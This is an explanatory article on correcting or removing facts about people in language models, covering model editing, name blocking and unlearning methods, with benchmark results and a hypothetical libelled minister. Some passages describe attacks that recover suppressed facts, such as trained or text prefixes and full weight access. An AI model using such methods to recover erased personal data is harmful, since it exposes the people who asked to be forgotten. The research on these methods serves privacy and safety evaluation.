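The researchers also asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After a MEMIT edit, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time when completing a sentence, but judged the same fact to be true only 37.3% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%. After a similar edit, a chatbot might complete a sentence about Marwick's convictions with "none" but still answer yes when a user asks whether a court convicted her of fraud.

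### Related facts and damage to other facts

After an edit, a model may stop listing a conviction for Marwick but still describe her prison sentence. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses several tests to find such problems. One checks whether the edit still works when the question refers to the person differently, such as "the minister from Leeds who trained as a vet". Another uses questions that take several steps to answer, such as "Does the government include anyone with a criminal record?" A third checks that the model's other facts about the person, such as her birthplace, have not changed.

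Direct questions also make a correction look more successful than it is. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) generates questions whose answers follow logically from an edit, and finds that editing methods do much worse on these than on the edited fact. A model may also still answer "Edda Marwick" when asked which minister a court convicted of fraud in 2014, because models seem to store the two directions of a fact separately.

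According to Yang and colleagues, a single edit does little harm to unrelated facts, but repeated edits are riskier. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, later batches undid much of the first, and each new batch worked less well than the last. Making all 1,000 edits in one batch improved MEMIT's success rate, but it was still below 30%.

Other experiments suggest that this damage can be avoided. Liu and colleagues set each method to preserve its earlier edits. With all nine methods, Llama-3-8B still gave the new answer more than 95% of the time after 2,000 edits on one dataset. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a version of MEMIT on two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On six tests of general ability, one model's average score stayed within 0.5 percentage points of its unedited score,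 and the other's within 1.8. However, such tests rarely cover little-known people, so a model can score well even if it has lost facts about them.

### Locating a fact and changing it

ROME is based on the assumption that a fact is best edited where the model recalls it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by editing different layers, and found that causal tracing gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. As with ablation, changing one layer can alter the model's answer even if the original fact is stored elsewhere.

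This also limits what a company can learn from an entity cell about how to correct a claim. Yona and colleagues tried to change one fact about Barack Obama, his spouse's name, in the layer that contains his entity cell. They steered the model rather than editing its weights. They added a vector at his name and adjusted it to make a different spouse more likely in four prompts, while keeping the model's answers the same in six prompts about other facts, such as his birthplace, party and daughters.

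The researchers present this as a single case study, and it proves little about correcting facts in general. The vector consists of thousands of numbers, so they could, unsurprisingly, fit it to ten prompts. They tested it on the same prompts they had used to adjust it, so the results don't show whether it would work for a new question such as "Who is Michelle Obama's husband?" They also adjusted all the activity in that layer, not just the Obama cell, and did not compare it with other layers. Obama is also one of the people the model has the most information about. The original answer returns as soon as the steering stops.

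### Whether the old answer is still there

A model may keep the old answer even if an edit passes every ordinary test. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) edited three models with five methods, then tried to recover the original answers without changing the weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that is placed before a question. When they tested it on 1,000 other edited facts, it restored the model's original answer 80% of the time. A prefix made of ordinary text, which a user could type into a chatbot, restored it 49% of the time.

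The same prefix also worked for facts it had not been trained on, so it can't simply have contained the answers. The edits apparently suppressed much of the original information without removing it. However, training the 16-vector prefix required the unedited model, so an ordinary user couldn't easily repeat the attack. Part of the effect may also come from generally better recall, since prefixes of this kind improved unedited models' recall of facts by 54% relative to normal prompting.

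Unlike the false claim about Marwick, most of the facts that Baser and colleagues replaced in this experiment were true, so the original answers had support in the models' training data. If the fraud claim came from a newspaper's false report, a prefix might recover it in the same way. If the model invented the claim, there might be nothing stored to recover, but the model could still invent it again.

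### Which remedy corrects the claim

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves | What happens to the nurse in Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the name | What users of one product can see | The claim in the weights, with no true statement in its place | The chatbot can't write her name either |
| Supplying the facts | What the model reads in one product | The claim in the weights | Little, if the entry makes clear that it is about the minister |
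| Editing the weights | The model's answer to some questions, wherever it runs | Often related claims, and sometimes the old answer itself | She may get the same edit |

Blocking Marwick's name hides the error without correcting it. A block can be justified for a few days while the company works on something better, especially if the chatbot's output includes an accusation of a serious crime or a home address. If the company makes the block permanent, it penalizes Marwick for its own mistake by removing her from the product when she asked for a correction.

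If the company controls the chatbot, supplying a correction with the question comes closest to what Marwick asked for, because users get a true statement about her and can still ask about everything else. But this leaves the weights unchanged, and if they contain personal data about her, the law may require the company to correct them too. Of these remedies, only editing carries over when other people download the weights, but the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on it alone.

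None of the three prevents the next false accusation. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily during training, or training models not to answer questions about people who aren't famous. Not answering would suit the nurse, about whom the model probably has no reliable information, but it would not help the minister, whose career people have good reason to ask about.

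## Making a model forget a person

Edda Marwick has left politics and now asks the developer to remove her from the model entirely, rather than just correct an answer about her. European law may require this if the weights contain personal data about her. A filter on her name would only hide the information, and model editing replaces one answer at a time. Unlearning is a broader approach that aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

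### The standard for forgetting

The developer could retrain the model from scratch without the data about Marwick. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing model.

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. The formal standard, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out, therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models,

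P(unlearning gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in R) + δ

and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, nobody could tell the two procedures apart from their results. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one than under the other. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large language model. In experiments, researchers instead train a "gold" model without the data and check whether the unlearned model behaves like it.

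A gold model may still answer some questions about Marwick correctly. It might guess from her name that she speaks English, or have learned it from other documents. If the developer removes one interview out of a thousand articles about her, the model should barely change. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular documents "untraining" and use "unlearning" only for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples that nobody has listed.

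Some researchers class privacy requests as untraining, which means removing the influence of specific training documents. That suits someone who appears in one staff list, but not a former minister who appears in thousands of documents, because nobody can identify them all.

A model that declines every question about Marwick may still store her birthplace in its weights. This suppression fails the standard because the gold model does not contain her birthplace. Some methods do not attempt deletion at all. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding an instruction to the prompt, or adjusting the model's output probabilities, leaves the original weights in place.

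### A politician without her election

Suppose Marwick won the seat of Northbrook in 2015 with 21,400 votes and Hugh Tarrowby came second with 20,900. Of the 3,000 articles in the training data that name her, 2,000 are profiles and interviews, and 1,000 are about the election, Tarrowby or the government. Before retraining the model without her, the developer has to decide what to leave out. The table shows what three retrained models would probably answer.

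| Question | Without the 2,000 profiles and interviews | Without all 3,000 articles | Without the sentences that name her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Marwick born? | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Who won Northbrook in 2015? | Marwick | A guess | A guess |
| Did Tarrowby win? | No | Possibly a guess | No, if another sentence mentions his defeat |
| How many votes did he get? | 20,900 | Possibly a guess | 20,900, if her name is not in the same sentence |

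The first model still contains information about Marwick. The second has lost information about part of Tarrowby's career, although he never asked for that. The third comes closest to what both might accept, but it may still have learned that somebody beat Tarrowby narrowly and later joined the government. If a user asks who won, it may name another politician, in which case a request to protect Marwick would have led to a false statement about someone else.

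*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a test of unlearning on famous people, uses the novelist Stephen King to show what a model should forget and what it should keep. The model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but not who plays Jack Torrance in the film. By the same rule, it should forget who won Northbrook but remember who came second.

That rule is clear enough for a test, but it may not match what the law requires or what the public wants. Northbrook's voters have an interest in knowing who represented them, and the right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression. A request to remove Marwick's address and family details, but keep her elections and offices, would be easier to justify, though the model would have to forget some facts about her and keep others.

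### The main methods

Most unlearning methods train the model further while minimising

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The developer computes the forget loss on text about Marwick and the retain loss on other text. The number α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Its forget loss is log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text it should forget. This loss has no lower limit, and cutting p from 1% to 0.1% lowers it as much as cutting p from 10% to 1%. Training therefore keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can ruin the model.

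Negative preference optimisation slows down as it succeeds. Its forget loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the same text and β controls how quickly the push fades. With β set to 1, the push on log p starts out as strong as with gradient ascent. By the time p has fallen to 1% of p₀, it is only about 2% as strong.

A simpler method, refusal training, teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about Marwick.

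Other methods change the model's internal activity. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), as *DETER* (2026) describes it, steers the activity on text about the target towards a random vector and preserves the activity on other text. In symbols, it minimises

‖h − c·u‖² + α × ‖h′ − h′₀‖²

Here h is the activity on text about the target, u is the random direction and c sets its length. h′ is the current activity on other text, and h′₀ is the activity on that text before unlearning. If the method works, later layers receive noise at "wick", where they used to receive "Leeds".

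Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, look for a direction specific to one person:

direction = average activity on prompts about the person − average activity on other prompts

The other prompts include questions about similar people, so that the direction does not just stand for "politician". The method weakens activity along this direction, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the effect permanently.

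A developer can also restrict the changes to selected neurons or layers. The simplest version would be to permanently switch off a person's entity cell, though only a few people seem to have one. Jin and colleagues trained only four neighbouring layers of Llama 3 at a time. Training the early layers worked best and left related facts intact, which fits the account in which early layers add a person's attributes at the end of the name. But they also suggest that such training may only distort the meaning of words connected with the person, and the facts could then remain elsewhere in the model.

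### Tests on invented people

To compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the deleted facts, researchers need facts that no model has seen. TOFU, a test that Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore uses 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) explains that they also check the model's answers about the other fictional authors, real authors and general facts. According to Savelli and colleagues, none of the methods in the original TOFU study fully deleted the information without making the model worse.

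*FAME* uses 1,000 fictional actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, with 20 facts per person. It tests removing whole people from a model and removing single facts about people the model should otherwise remember. The table shows how closely Llama 3.2 1B's answers matched the facts it was supposed to forget, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best score is the one closest to the gold model's, which is not necessarily the lowest.

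| Model | Whole people | Single facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Gold model | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained facts | 63.8 | 77.2 |
| Gradient ascent while keeping predictions on retained facts stable | 38.1 | 64.6 |
| Training to profess ignorance | 0.1 | 65.4 |

Gradient ascent seems to work well for forgetting whole people only because it badly damaged the model. The model's score on facts it should have kept fell from 80.5 to 36.3. The method that kept other predictions stable did fairly well on whole people but left most single facts in place, which is discouraging for a request to remove Marwick's address but keep her public career. In a model with three billion weights, the same method scored about 40 on both tasks, compared with about 29 for the gold models, so the gap between the tasks may be specific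 to the smaller model.

*FAME* also reveals a problem with the gold standard. One fictional person, Monica Hughes, was born on 21 March 1987. The gold model gave her birthday as 26 July 1984, while the model trained to profess ignorance said it was not well versed in the subject. Savelli and colleagues count that reply against the model because it is a sign that the model once saw her data. But Marwick would probably not want a developer to replace her real birthday with an invented one. A model that declined to answer questions about every unfamiliar name would avoid both problems, since its refusal would reveal nothing about her in particular.

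The test covers five languages, but each fictional person appears in only one, and the main results combine all five. The test therefore can't show whether a model that forgets Marwick in English will also forget her in German. A 2024 study by Minseok Choi and others, which Savelli and colleagues cite, found that forgetting doesn't necessarily carry over from one language to another.

Models forget invented people more easily than real ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that unlearning made models that accept images lose facts from fine-tuning much faster than facts from their original training. Fine-tuned facts are often isolated, and the model has only just learned them. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that in some tests for such models, the models had never properly memorised the invented people, so there was little to forget.

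### Tests on famous people

*RWKU* tests unlearning on 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, whom models already learned about in their original training. The unlearning method receives only the person's name and the model. The model first generates texts about the person, which serve as the material to forget. The test uses 13,131 questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about the forgotten people, more than half of them phrased to draw out hidden knowledge. Another 11,379 cover neighbouring facts.

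The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed one at a time. Each score measures overlap with the correct answers, so it should be low for the forgotten person and high for neighbouring facts.

| Method | Direct questions | Fill in the blank | Questions that probe for hidden knowledge | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
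| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 1.9 | 26.2 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.0 | 33.4 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 13.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

The instruction produced the most forgetting, although it changed no weights. A low score on questions is therefore poor evidence that the model's knowledge was deleted. Likewise, after refusal training, the model stopped answering questions but could still complete most sentences about the person.

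Every method damaged knowledge of neighbouring facts. Negative preference optimisation removed more about the person than gradient ascent did, but it also lowered the score for neighbouring facts by 18 points, compared with 12 for gradient ascent. For Marwick, neighbouring facts would include those about Tarrowby and the other members of her government.

Questions that gave facts about a person and asked for the name were among the most effective at recovering information the model was supposed to have forgotten, so a developer has to test these as well as questions that give the name and ask for the facts.

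Developers would also have to handle many requests. Jin and colleagues tested removing several people at once. With gradient ascent, the model began to collapse at 30 people. Negative preference optimisation could not remove groups of people without harming the rest of the model. Refusal training remained stable, but it is the method that most clearly leaves facts in the model. These results are from 2024 and cover models with at most eight billion weights. *PRMU* (2026) offers a similar test of public figures for models that accept images.

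### Facts that appear often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found that facts are harder to remove the more often they appear in the training data. They trained four small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with some people appearing ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent to remove single attributes, such as a person's employer.

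Afterwards, the smallest model answered fewer than 20% of the questions about employers correctly, whether or not it had seen the person often. But when it had to complete a biography, it did about 20 percentage points better for the people it had seen often. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which suppressed answers to questions more effectively while keeping the information available for completing a text.

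Krishnan and colleagues then tested OLMo-7B, whose public training data let them count how often facts appear. They used capitals, book authors and a mixed set of facts, and the frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. Even when OLMo stopped giving the answer for a frequent fact, its score for judging that answer true or false stayed above 99%. After unlearning, rare facts scored consistently lower on both tests.

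It is therefore harder to make a model forget Marwick the minister than a private person whose phone number appears in one staff list. For the private person, the difficulty is finding out whether the model has learned the number at all.

### What to put in a request

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a request to forget facts doesn't match what the model has learned. For each of 20 authors from TOFU, they prepared five learned facts that were included in the request, five learned facts that were left out of it, and five facts that the model had never learned.

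When the researchers applied gradient ascent only to the named facts that the model had learned, the average probability score for the right answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For the omitted facts about the same person, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624. The score for facts about other authors fell almost as far, to 0.658, so the method had weakened the model in general, and forgetting had barely spread from the named facts to the omitted ones.

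Adding the facts the model had never learned lowered the score for other authors to 0.412, while the score for the facts it should forget fell only slightly further, to 0.292. If the nurse in Hull sends the developer a full list of her personal details and the model has learned none of them, unlearning could damage answers about other people without helping her.

Kim and colleagues suggest first asking the model about the person, then targeting only the claims it repeats consistently. These include false claims, which is sensible because users will see those too. In most of their tests, this method preserved other knowledge better than simpler ways of listing what to forget, but it can't find facts that the model doesn't reveal when asked.

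### Whether the right facts come back

If the claim that Marwick committed fraud came from a newspaper's false report, she might want the model to forget only that report. An ideal method would restore the answers the model gave before it was trained on the report. Unlike model editing, unlearning doesn't require a replacement answer, only the text to remove.

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning methods can undo the effects of training a model on false facts about people. Llama 3 8B originally got 65.8% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people right. The researchers then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false facts about these people, in several versions with different amounts of unrelated text. In one version, accuracy fell to 45.7%. Negative preference optimisation then raised it to 63.4% without using any correct facts about these people, while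 gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%.

When the false passages had corrupted an answer, negative preference optimisation restored the right one 73% of the time. Gradient ascent did so 21% of the time, and in 66% of cases it replaced one wrong answer with another. Gradient ascent might therefore replace a false birthplace for Marwick with another false one.

The model more easily recovered the kinds of facts it had known well to begin with. It usually recovered people's citizenship, for example, but not their cause of death. The setup also made unlearning easier, because the false facts were recent additions and the researchers had confined both the false training and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights. A libel in the original training data would probably be more deeply embedded.

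The result was much worse in a harder test, where the researchers replaced the names in Wikipedia passages about other people with those of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of three unlearning methods brought it above 32.4%. This resembles the case where two people share a name and a model has learned many statements about one that are true of the other.

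### When forgotten facts return

Later training can bring forgotten facts back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites several studies in which language models recovered facts after fine-tuning on data that contained none of the forgotten answers. Developers routinely fine-tune their models, so Marwick's details could reappear without anyone trying to recover them. If an unlearned model regains a phone number after training on data that doesn't contain it, the number must have survived in its weights, because a gold model couldn't regain it that way.

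Compressing a model can have a similar effect, because rounding the weights can undo some of the small changes that unlearning made. But Hu and colleagues found that this barely happened with private details. They trained a model to memorise the year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 fictional people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details.

Even so, with full access to the weights, the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes that one method had supposedly removed. That is the most extreme figure. Ordinary chatbot users don't have such access, but anyone who downloads an open model does.

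Facts may also return when a user asks in another language or describes the person instead of naming them. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing it, and that this is especially common for entities with many links to others. Marwick's election is one such link, so a model that no longer responds to her name may still retrieve facts about her when asked about Tarrowby's defeat.

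### Claims of more lasting removal

Mahmood and colleagues tested their method with questions that referred to the forgotten subject in different ways, including by nickname, by description, with the name masked and in several languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions that recovered information about the subject fell from 63.9% to 20.2%. With four other methods, the share was between 54% and 75%, and three of them raised it above the original model's level.

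The researchers also checked whether words associated with the subject were still unusually probable at the start of an answer. A smaller Llama model never mentioned the subjects' names after unlearning, but the associated words were three times as probable as before. The method had changed the output without weakening the underlying association. Even for the successful models, Mahmood and colleagues do not guarantee that deletion is irreversible, and a recovery rate of one in five is too high to support such a guarantee.

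*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) has the strongest result on whether forgetting lasts through later training. Its method treats each matrix of weights as a whole, while standard optimisers adjust each weight separately. After making a model forget 10% of a dataset, the researchers trained it further on a tenth of that data and measured how easily it could reproduce the forgotten answers. Throughout this training, a model treated with a version of negative preference optimisation stayed close to one that had never seen the forgotten data.

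This is better evidence of durable removal than a low score on questions, because it uses the right comparison. But it comes from one kind of attack on one controlled dataset, so it doesn't show that the method would remove a model's knowledge of a former minister who appears in thousands of documents.

### Leaving the person out beforehand

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the training data. Much of the evidence comes from efforts to keep dangerous subjects out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, compared models with 6.9 billion weights trained with and without filtering. *DETER* describes filtering as substantially more durable than unlearning after training. It also reports that adding active suppression of a subject during training to filtering more than doubled the model's resistance to relearning it, compared with filtering alone or RMU, an unlearning method.

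These studies measure how hard it is to teach the model the missing subject again. That matters less for a person, because someone who can train a model on Marwick's phone number already has the number. It matters more whether the model can produce it when nobody supplies it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded data, though this independence doesn't determine how fast the model could learn such data later. So if a phone number appears only in documents that the developer left out, the model can produce it only by luck, a guarantee that no current unlearning method offers.

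However, filtering first has to find every document about the person. A filter for "Edda Marwick" would miss pages that call her "the member for Northbrook" and would remove pages about the nurse who shares her name. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards too much. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead, which could hide Marwick's name from training but keep Tarrowby's 20,900 votes.

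Filtering the training data also can't help people who ask to be removed after the model is trained. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, acknowledges that developers will still need unlearning for restrictions that arise later. One compromise is to train a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites work in which such a model matched one trained only on harmless data, but this takes much more compute than adjusting the existing weights.

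The developer could suppress Marwick's private details now and leave them out of the next model's training data. If the current weights are already public, neither step changes the copies people have downloaded.
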